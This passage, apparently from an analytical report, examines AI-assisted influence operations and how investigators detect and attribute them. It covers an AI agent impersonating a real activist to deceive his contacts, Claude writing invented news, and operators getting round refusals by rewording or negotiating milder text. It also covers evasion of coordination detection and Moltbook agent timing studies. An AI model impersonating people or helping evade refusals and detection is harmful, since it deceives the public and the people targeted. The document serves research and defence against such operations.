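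The person chose the party to support (the Awami League, which lost power in 2024), the rural audience, the tone and the format. Claude invented the details of events within those limits, and the scripts controlled the publishing. An operation can therefore run almost unattended without a model being in charge. Calling the channels "bots" would describe their publishing accurately but hide the role of the person, who wrote in an internal message that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work.

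In one operation, several people shared an AI agent and used it to impersonate a real activist. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for official media of the group's political wing. The operators had the agent clone the activist's Telegram account and read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and then told it that it was now him. The agent held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that AI was involved.

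The agent kept long-term memory files with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The operation also had a content-approval committee and a chain of reviewers. Anthropic does not say whether the committee read live messages before they went out. Reviewing every reply would have slowed conversations, so the committee may have approved only the persona and its instructions. The term "human in the loop" could describe either arrangement.

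If a platform had labelled the account a bot, his contacts would have had a reason to stop talking, but they still would not have known which organisation was reading their answers. This mattered because the same operation was compiling psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from about 52,000 archived messages. A "human" label would have been worse, because the contacts already assumed they were talking to a human and needed to know whether it was the man they knew.

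A model can also build a system that later runs without it. An operation in Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to develop software for profiling voters and managing about a thousand fake X accounts. The software was also designed to inflate view counts, which needs no language model once the code exists. X might therefore correctly see a conventional bot network while Anthropic correctly sees extensive AI involvement.

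### Who filled each role

The table shows the roles in eight of these operations. "Unclear" means the published evidence does not establish who or what filled the role.

| Operation | Owning | Directing | Composing | Approving | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state media | State outlets, plus a channel posing as independent | Editors and staff | Staff and Claude | Editors, at least in part | Outlets |
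| Kenyan tweets | Fake accounts, perhaps also influencers | One operator, client unknown | Operator and Claude | Unclear | Unclear |
| China's "cyber special operations" | Police-linked teams, behind fake accounts | Officials | Staff and locally run models | Unclear | Staff, perhaps with software |
| Dark Clark's research centre | Operators, behind an invented person | Operators | Mostly local researchers | Unclear | The centre |
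| Date Bait | Scam network | Supervisors | Chatbot, staff and ChatGPT | Unclear for automated replies, staff for their own | Chatbot, staff and automated replies |
| Influence service of 2025 | Commercial operator | Clients and operator, with Claude choosing individual actions | Claude | Unclear | Software |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person | The same person | Claude | Unclear, perhaps nobody | Scripts |
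| Impersonated activist | Opposition network | Network, with the agent steering conversations | Agent | Committee for some content, unclear for live replies | Agent |

People set the aim in every row. Models sometimes chose the next action, but none of them decided to support the Awami League or to defraud Indonesian men. People also set the aims of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report. Some of these operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, but people still selected the targets and reviewed the results. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so serious harm did not require a high degree of autonomy.

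Takedown reports have the most gaps on approval. They rarely show whether a person read a post before it went out, because developers and platforms usually have no record of it.

Models also refused some requests, but in these examples the refusals changed the wording or the choice of tool, not the aim. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a document as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording. ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi, which went ahead without it. These examples probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because an operator who gives up after a refusal leaves no campaign for a developer to report.

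### How much difference the model made

An operation does not necessarily reach more people when a model does more of the work. OpenAI rated Dark Clark five on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, higher than any other it had disrupted, although the operation used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. By contrast, Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of those it identified drew little observable response.

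The people behind an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and offered them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

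Real editors may have made the difference by giving the articles access to an audience, though articles differ from comments in many other ways. Editors also did part of the approval work without knowing whom they were dealing with. However, one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where, according to Bot Mutiny, staff do not review posts before publication.

The six Rybar tweets are a cleaner comparison because one prompt produced them all. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. That is reasonable for differences among these tweets, since a model wrote all of them, but it doesn't show whether tweets written by people would have done better or worse on the same accounts.

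Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, made a similar point when the company began publishing these cases. Michigan Public (2024) reported that none of the operations OpenAI had disrupted relied only on AI-generated content. Nimmo said they mixed it with content made by people, and that AI did not solve the main problem of reaching people in a credible way.

A model can still save a lot of work. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after it began using AI to produce articles. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

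This is stronger evidence than most takedown reports offer, because it compares the same site's output with and without AI and does not rely on the operators' own claims. But it covers only one site, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a larger budget or a busier period in the news. If the model was responsible, it mainly let the operators produce more without losing persuasiveness. Labeling the site as human-run or as propaganda would not have revealed the change, because both labels were accurate before and after the operators began using AI.

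### Limits of the evidence

The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Every case from a developer's records involves AI, so these reports cannot show what share of influence operations use it. The cases also don't show AI moving steadily from assistant to decision-maker. Claude was already choosing actions for the influence service in 2025, while Dark Clark, which OpenAI exposed in October 2026, used ChatGPT mostly for clerical work.

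Many of the figures come from the operators. Messages from the Date Bait scammers suggest that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. The Malaysian operators' own dashboard software recorded engagement in the millions for one official's account. Dark Clark's staff took credit for events they had nothing to do with, perhaps because their reports went to a superior.

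Unflattering figures are easier to believe because someone trying to impress a superior has little reason to invent them. One Chinese progress report recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. Public evidence can support other claims. OpenAI found the hashtag that the reports mentioned and a website whose logo matched a phrase in them, but it could not check most of what the user described as happening offline.

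A developer also cannot see what people do with other models. The Chinese teams ran their own models on local machines, so those prompts would not appear in OpenAI's records. What is known of this work comes from one person who used ChatGPT for editing. Operators who did all their work on such models might never appear in a developer's report. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African one after a tip from outside investigators.

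Developers choose which cases to publish, and they report on how well their own safeguards worked. Outsiders usually cannot read the prompts, so mistakes are hard to catch. Anthropic's account of an operation it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates contains an inconsistency. A user had Claude write testimony for two people to give to the United Nations Human Rights Council. In its summary of trends, Anthropic lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its description of the case, it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience. It is therefore uncertain whether the two people read Claude's words to the council as their own.

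## How investigators find and attribute mixed operations

Before a company can publish a takedown report, its investigators have to work out which accounts belong together and, if they can, who runs them. They can often do both without deciding whether each account is a bot.

### From single accounts to networks

Facebook (2018) announced in July that it had removed 32 pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because they formed a network that misled others about who was behind it. Facebook did not know who ran them and did not say in the announcement whether people or software did the posting. That December, Gleicher (2018) released a video explaining the term and how it differs from "fake news". A month later, in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*, Gleicher (2019) wrote that Facebook was taking down two networks for their behaviour, not the content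 of their posts.

Under the rule, a platform doesn't have to judge whether each post is true. Fifty accounts for invented nurses break it even if they post only accurate stories about hospital waiting times, but the weather bot doesn't. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) reports that Facebook had by then found more than 150 such campaigns in more than 50 countries.

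In a 2020 post on bots, Twitter similarly argued that an account's overall behaviour matters more than whether software runs it. The company preferred the broader term "platform manipulation", which also covers deceptive activity by people.

In *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), Camille François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika, distinguished manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, any of which can give a platform a reason to step in. Facebook, for example, banned 20 people and organisations in Myanmar in August 2018, including military officials, mainly because of who they were. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour concerns behaviour. Automation is only one kind of behaviour, so "is it a bot?" covers a small part of one of the three categories. OpenAI's threat reports use much the same division, with "completions" (what the model produced) in place of content.

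### How coordination detection works

Most bot detectors score one account at a time. Coordination detection compares accounts with one another, usually in four steps:

1. Choose a trace that accounts leave, such as the links they share, their hashtags or the times of their posts.
2. Compare every pair of accounts, and calculate how likely their similarity would be if they had acted independently.
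3. Keep only the links between pairs whose similarity would be very improbable.
4. Inspect the clusters of accounts that remain connected.

Suppose that 5,000 accounts discuss the planned bus cuts in one month, and that each shares ten of the same 200 equally popular articles. Two people who choose independently will have 10 × 10 / 200 = 0.5 articles in common on average. The chance of exactly *k* in common is

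P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(190, 10 − *k*) / C(200, 10),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The chance of six or more is about one in two million, which sounds like proof of coordination. But 5,000 accounts make about 12.5 million pairs, so around six pairs would get that far by luck. With a threshold of seven, the expected number of lucky pairs falls below 0.1. The table applies that threshold to four pairs.

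| Pair of accounts | Articles in common | Keep the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Two strangers who oppose the cuts | 1 | No |
| A member of a bus users' group and one of the lobbying firm's invented teachers | 3 | No |
| Two of the firm's invented teachers | 7 | Yes |
| Two members of the bus users' group | 9 | Yes |

If the other pairs look similar, two clusters emerge. One contains the firm's 40 teachers, and the other contains 25 members of the bus users' group, who pass on most of what is in its weekly newsletter. Both results are correct, because the accounts in each cluster did not choose their articles independently. But the calculation doesn't measure whether anyone lied about who they were. A stricter threshold of eight would make matters worse, because the firm varied its lists a little, so its accounts would start to drop out while the genuine activists stayed in.

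The fourth step therefore needs other evidence, such as login records or account creation dates. Investigators could also phone the bus users' group, which presumably has a secretary.

Sharing a rare item is much stronger evidence that accounts are connected than sharing a popular one, because thousands of unconnected people may share the same front page. OpenAI relied on this when it traced the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The campaign's original hashtag, roughly "right-wing symbiont", was awkward Japanese that few native speakers would write. A more idiomatic version appeared in November 2025, and one YouTube channel used both on copies of the same video. An X account that posted the original hashtag had otherwise done little except insult a well-known Chinese dissident and a human rights group in January. This connected two campaigns that had seemed separate.

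Action against fake accounts has disrupted genuine activists' plans even when investigators knew the activists were genuine. One of the pages that Facebook removed in July 2018, "Resisters", had created an event for a protest against a far-right rally in Washington. Its fake administrators persuaded the administrators of five legitimate pages to co-host the event, and those pages posted details about transport and meeting places. Facebook disabled the event, contacted the five pages and prepared to notify some 2,600 users who had shown interest and more than 600 who had said they would attend. Fake accounts had created the event, but real activists were helping to organise the protest, so a single label for the whole event would have been wrong about some of the people involved.

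### Clues that gave operations away

A French advertising agency filled roughly 70 fake news sites with Claude's articles, and the sites looked like separate local newsrooms. Anthropic connected them because they all ran behind a single deployment on a hosting service, which led back to one operator account. The operator had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the fake X accounts that commented on the articles were also created that summer. On 11 September, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, each with its tone adjusted for a different region.

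The timing alone would be weak evidence, since real newspapers often publish the same agency report within minutes of each other. But competing newspapers don't normally share one operator's hosting account or credit stories to journalists who don't exist.

OpenAI investigated "Fish Food", its name for the operation linked to Rybar, by comparing posts with its own records. It found exact matches on X for six tweets generated from a single prompt. The tweets were worded differently, so comparing them with one another would have revealed much less. Texts from another batch appeared on four Telegram accounts, where two of the posts quoted the other two. Readers would have seen accounts responding to each other, although one user had requested both sides of the exchange.

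An exact match is good evidence that the words had a common source, but not that one person controlled the accounts. Someone may have passed the texts to account owners who were paid to post them or who agreed with them. The user in this case also had ChatGPT translate a list of services for clients. The list included a "network of amplifiers", which could mean fake accounts or willing people.

A small amount of AI use exposed the International Burke Institute, an operation run mostly without AI. Users in Russia had generated social media posts with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI followed the posts to the website they promoted. Its models had not written the site's articles. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. A report on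 Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" in the name of the traffic-light coalition.

Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI's findings indicate that ChatGPT played a smaller role, mainly in promoting the institute, than the article's subheading suggests by crediting it with building the institute. The institute has disputed press coverage of the findings. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

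Investigators can also use AI-written posts to find related accounts that don't appear to have used the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", whose likely Chinese operators used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. Other X accounts falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been stolen. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly reposted and replied to the campaign's accounts. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours.

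OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the tweet, because many strangers might quote a popular tweet on the same day. All of the accounts looked inauthentic. They were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them without prompting from OpenAI. The suspensions support the judgement that the accounts were fake, but they are weaker evidence that both groups had the same operator. OpenAI describes the link only as likely. It was also the target of the false claims, which gives it an interest in blaming a foreign government's supporters.

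The same report covers "Data Center Bandwagon", a campaign that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, and OpenAI acknowledges that the campaign exploited existing concerns. A reader who learned only that "Chinese bots" were complaining about data centres might dismiss real residents who make the same complaint.

### How far an operation spreads

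Finding a network does not show that anyone listened to it. To assess that, OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The table lists its six categories.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan tweets, "Tech and Tariffs" |
| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | French agency's news sites |
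| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (lower end), "Fish Food" (top end) |
| Four | Mainstream media | Radio Lengo Songo |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | Dark Clark |
| Six | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | No OpenAI case so far |

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations exceeded category two. Later cases have reached categories four and five, but the published cases are too selective a sample to show a trend.

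The scale records where content travelled and is a poor measure of how many people it persuaded. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, an operation defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina reached category four because regional news sites had published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, stayed in category three. Companies also have some latitude in applying the categories. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in category three but said it had no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos, which sounds more like category two.

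### One actor across two companies' models

OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024) describes a network of about 150 accounts on X and Facebook that often praised Azerbaijan. The operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies for the personas, analyse other people's posts, draft replies and proofread them. Because they relied on the models for so much, OpenAI's ban in June 2024 halted most of the work at once, and the accounts stopped posting for weeks. Some started again in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-written, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

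In April 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) exposed the commercial influence service that used Claude to choose its personas' actions. Six months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked that service to the actor behind A2Z and said Anthropic's detailed report had made the connection possible.

OpenAI did not publish its evidence that the two operations were linked. Both ran personas on X and Facebook and appeared commercial, but many unrelated services would fit that description, so outsiders have to take the link largely on trust. Axios reported the link as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools. The dates fit at least as well with the actor having switched from one to the other, since OpenAI had banned the network in June 2024 and some other model was apparently writing for it by the end of August.

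Platforms can add evidence that AI developers don't have. OpenAI began investigating a Russian operation aimed at African readers after a lead from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) reports that Meta confirmed an Instagram account's Iranian connection after OpenAI shared its findings. In the Burke Institute case, Brandt writes that Meta reviewed OpenAI's information, acted against related accounts, and found that the operators had tried to place papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites.

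### Country, organisation and person

Linking two operations to one actor doesn't identify the actor. In a post that Facebook (2018) published with the July takedown, Alex Stamos, then the company's chief security officer, wrote that investigators first look for the group that carried out the activity and then for its sponsor.

A sponsor's involvement is a matter of degree. Stamos cited a ten-step spectrum by Jason Healey, which runs from states that try to stop attacks from their territory to states whose own forces carry them out. Stamos placed the Russian military intelligence hackers of 2016 at the far end. He wrote that most observers put the Internet Research Agency between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered".

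Stamos also sorted the evidence into four kinds:

- Political motives are hard for a company to judge, and he thought Facebook should not comment publicly on those of governments.
- Signs of coordination can be coincidences. Sharing a secret, such as stolen data that nobody has published yet, is much stronger evidence than talking in a public forum.
- An actor's methods can point to a known group, but others can copy them once they are public.
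- Technical traces are the best basis for naming someone, when there are enough of them.

An Internet Research Agency account was an administrator of the "Resisters" Facebook page for seven minutes, which helped Facebook find the network the page belonged to. Facebook declined to say that the agency ran the network, because genuine political groups had also interacted with the agency's content. It still removed the network, because its rules did not require it to know who was responsible.

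In recent reports, investigators are often confident about which country was behind an operation but much less confident about other details. The table gives the published findings for six operations. The last is a campaign that Anthropic linked to the Bina Cultural Observatory, an Iranian state propaganda body.

| Operation | Country | Organisation | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute promotion | Russia, very likely | Not established | Not established |
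| "Data Center Bandwagon" | China, likely | Probably a private company with provincial government clients | Not named |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | China, likely | Not established | Not established |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | China | A state security contractor, with low confidence | Not named |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Bangladesh | No proof that the party was involved | One person in Gaibandha District, not named |
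| Bina Observatory campaign | Iran | The observatory | A director-level official, not named |

A phrase such as "a Chinese operation" could mean that the operators prompted in Chinese, that a company in China was doing paid work, or that a Chinese ministry gave the order. Language is a good clue to where operators come from, but it doesn't reliably show who employs them.

Evidence of which organisation is behind an operation often comes from the operators themselves. The Iranian users whom Anthropic banned hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. Some of their documents carried official footers. People have little reason to lie to a chatbot in private, but an operator who has read threat reports knows that the developer may be reading and could name a false employer to mislead it. Anthropic also checked the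 users' roles against public sources, so its conclusion is stronger than if it had relied on the prompts alone.

### Agents that do not look alike

Coordination detection works only if accounts resemble one another in some way that investigators can see. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., *Science*, 2026) warns of operations whose accounts may lack such a resemblance. These swarms are groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. If the lobbying firm gave each invented teacher its own agent, one might quote bus timetables while another complained about missing hospital appointments. If the agents also chose their articles as independently as strangers do, the test above would not detect the coordination.

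According to Anthropic, the people who impersonated an Iranian activist shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. They all used the same AI agent platform, with the same instructions in every workspace. Anthropic notes that in such setups, the people producing content never need to coordinate or even know one another. The shared instructions left a public trace, because the output replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with an exiled group's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Sincere supporters of the group also use that version, so the slogan alone could not have identified the accounts.

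One reply is that a swarm's agents cannot be independent in every respect and still do their job. To make a town seem united against the cuts, they have to push compatible views to the same audience at about the same time, and slight similarities add up. Suppose pairs of the firm's teachers now have one article in common on average, instead of the 0.5 that chance predicts. Hardly any pair would reach the threshold of seven. But forty accounts make 780 pairs, so the total would be about 780 shared articles. Independent choices would give an average of 390, with a standard deviation of about 19, so luck could not plausibly explain the difference.

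It is hard to know which forty accounts to add up, because a collection of 5,000 contains far too many groups of that size to test them all. Investigators would need a lead from elsewhere, such as a batch of accounts opened in the same week or a developer's record of who requested the posts. The bus users' group would also fail the test.

When an operator runs a model on their own computer, the developer has no record of its use and cannot cut off access the way OpenAI cut off A2Z's. Investigators have caught operators who used such models because the operators also used a monitored model for something else, such as polishing the report on the Takaichi campaign.

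That reply works only while operators keep using monitored models. OpenAI says it does not know why the operators of "Tech and Tariffs" and "Data Center Bandwagon" chose an American model when other Chinese campaigns emphasise local ones.

Platforms would still have records of logins, advertising payments and account creation dates, whatever model wrote the posts. Operators are trying to disguise this evidence too. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" had ChatGPT edit a report on how to keep backup accounts and separate their activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Varying the posts is now easy, but obtaining hundreds of accounts that share no phone numbers, payment cards or internet connections probably still takes money and time.

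## What is observed when AI agents act for people

ChatPlace, a start-up whose customers run small businesses through Instagram, sells a product that uses Anthropic's Claude models to answer followers' messages and comments in the account owner's voice. According to Anthropic's *ChatPlace gives solo creators an AI marketing team with Claude*, the product can assess whether a follower is likely to buy, restart a conversation that has gone quiet, book a meeting and take payment while the owner is offline. ChatPlace reports 100,000 monthly users across its products.

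Anthropic permits and advertises this use, but the technique resembles the impersonation of the Iranian activist, in which an agent also learned one man's style and then talked to his contacts. The difference is that ChatPlace's customers own the accounts and ask for the service, though a follower cannot tell this from the messages.

When ChatPlace tried other models, followers found the replies robotic and lost trust in the creators. It chose Claude partly because Claude's replies sounded more authentic. Anthropic does not say whether followers learn that a model is answering. Someone who asks a fitness coach about a sore knee might reasonably want to know whether the coach will ever see the question. Labelling the account a bot would not show this, because the coach may write the next reply.

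### People steering agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents typically ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's computer and accounts. A scheduler called the heartbeat starts the agent at set intervals. The agent then reads text files about its personality, memory and tasks, and acts on them. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity.

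On Moltbook, people could pass as AI agents, the reverse of the impersonation that platforms usually worry about. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, which belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Reporters at 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. Another researcher found that several viral screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

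People also shape what genuine agents post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that the owner writes the files that set an agent's beliefs, manner and subjects, and may leave it a lot of freedom or very little. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents also fetch a checklist of instructions from Moltbook's server, by default every 30 minutes, and work through it.

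Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived snapshots of these instructions with what the agents did. Daily posts fell by half after Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. An agent that nobody had prompted for a week would therefore still be following instructions from its owner and from the people who run the site.

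### What posting rhythm can show

Li tried to separate agents that post on their own schedule from agents that people prompt. A heartbeat should produce regular gaps between posts, and a person who tells an agent to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = *s* / *m*,

where *m* is the average gap between an agent's posts and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly even gaps give a CoV of 0. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Comments did not count, because agents often write them in reaction to others.

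The data covered 55,932 agents over two weeks. Among those with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The other agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify, so the human-influenced group is only about one in ten of all agents.

Many things besides prompting affect the CoV. The table gives its value for four invented posting records.

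| Posting record | What sets the timing | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post every four hours | Scheduler | 0 | Autonomous |
| The same for 60 gaps, plus one gap of 44 hours | Scheduler, then a site failure | 1.09 | Human-influenced |
| Three posts a minute apart, at the same time every day | Scheduler | 1.41 | Human-influenced |
| One post a day after breakfast, give or take an hour | Person | 0.06 | Autonomous |

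The second record matters because Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for 44 hours according to Li. Li says the calculation leaves out gaps of under a second, but doesn't say whether it leaves out the gap caused by the shutdown. If it included that gap, an agent that acted at perfectly regular intervals before and after the shutdown could count as human-influenced.

Li's main check on the method uses the same shutdown. Moltbook had reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular records, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts. But the difference could appear even if nobody had prompted any posts, because agents that were active before the shutdown and came straight back would have the long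 gap in their records, while agents that joined later would not.

The paper also contradicts itself about who returned first. In one passage, people reconnected their agents and posted before the scheduled agents did. In another, scheduled agents needed no reconnecting and resumed before people came back. Li's start and end times for the shutdown are almost 68 hours apart, not 44. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

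Li could not measure the classifier's accuracy because the study had no agents known to be autonomous or prompted. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the characteristics of owners' X accounts, were unrelated to the timing classes. Li interprets this to mean that each sign captures a different side of human influence, but it could equally mean that some of them, perhaps including timing, do not capture it at all.

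Press reports repeated Li's conclusion that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous. None of six viral phenomena, including the religion Crustafarianism, started with an agent that Li classed as autonomous, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. Since 15.3% of classified agents counted as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The open database and the invented screenshots are better reasons to doubt that agents founded the religion unaided.

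Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same measure to the 100 most active agents still posting in early March, and drew the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. Ninety-nine had a CoV above 0.7, their cut-off for "irregular". Many of these agents acted in rapid bursts, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is faster than a person can type. The researchers concluded that software was sending posts and comments in batches.

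Both results may be correct for the accounts each study examined, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments and looked only at the busiest agents. Still, irregular timing was evidence of a person in one study and of a program in the other.

*Autoreflection* (2026) proposes a more cautious rule, under which posting exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night for a week, can establish automation, but irregular posting is only weak evidence of a person. An agent may post off schedule because another user mentioned it, a service limited its requests or its owner's laptop shut down. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports such interruptions in a study of Moltbook agents run by the researchers themselves. They scheduled a session every 20 minutes and restarted it by hand when it hit a technical limit. They therefore affected when the agents posted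 without requesting any particular post.

Regular timing is also limited evidence, because it shows only that software carried out the actions. Li's rule might classify the retired teacher's account as autonomous because she schedules her posts.

One agent in *Autoreflection*, eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of them, each over 700 characters, arrived less than a millisecond apart, so software must have submitted them. Moltbook still suspended the agent briefly because it failed a test meant to prove that it was an AI. The agent had recommended letting only a restricted helper program read the site, and an agent set up that way could not answer a test that Moltbook delivered through its posts.

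Four other accounts produced 32% of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Most platforms would remove these accounts for being bots. Every account on Moltbook is meant to be a bot, so Moltbook could object only to the flooding.

Moltbook was still online in July 2026, although Li had described it as largely wound down by early February. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts up to 9 March, but found that 93% of agents with at least five actions had already become inactive. Some later researchers have avoided the question of who is posting. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that the accounts it covers were non-human, and limits its findings to text that reads as if an agent wrote it.

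### The shopper and the shopper's browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of how the assistant works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

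The user sets the aim, Perplexity's servers work out the steps, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out. Amazon has to decide whether the visitor is its customer or a bot. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's allegations that the companies agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and that Perplexity later resumed it, disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

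Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain that Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems. She also ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

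On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order. The judges found that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

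The decision concerned a temporary order and did not settle the case. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding. They sent the case back to the district court. Amazon said it remained confident and was considering its next steps.

Even if the ruling stands, Amazon will sometimes need to treat the agent differently from its user. According to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers. If Comet scrolls past an ad for running shoes while buying a kettle for a customer, Amazon would be right to accept the order as the customer's and to leave the ad view off the advertiser's bill, because no person saw the ad.

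### How many agents disclose that they are AI

Amazon's problem would be smaller if agents identified themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that most of the 30 agents it covers do not disclose by default that they are AI, either to their users or to third parties. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* puts the number at 21 and adds that only seven agents have published both the IP addresses they use and stable user-agent strings, the text a program uses to identify itself to a website.

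Those details let a site recognise an agent whose operator wants it to be recognised. They are less useful when the operator does not, because any program can copy another's user-agent string, a problem that signed requests are meant to solve. Leon Staufer, one of the researchers, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and scrapers apart. That seems too strong for the seven agents with published details, but fair for many of the others. The figures count products, not visits, so they do not show how much agent traffic goes undeclared.

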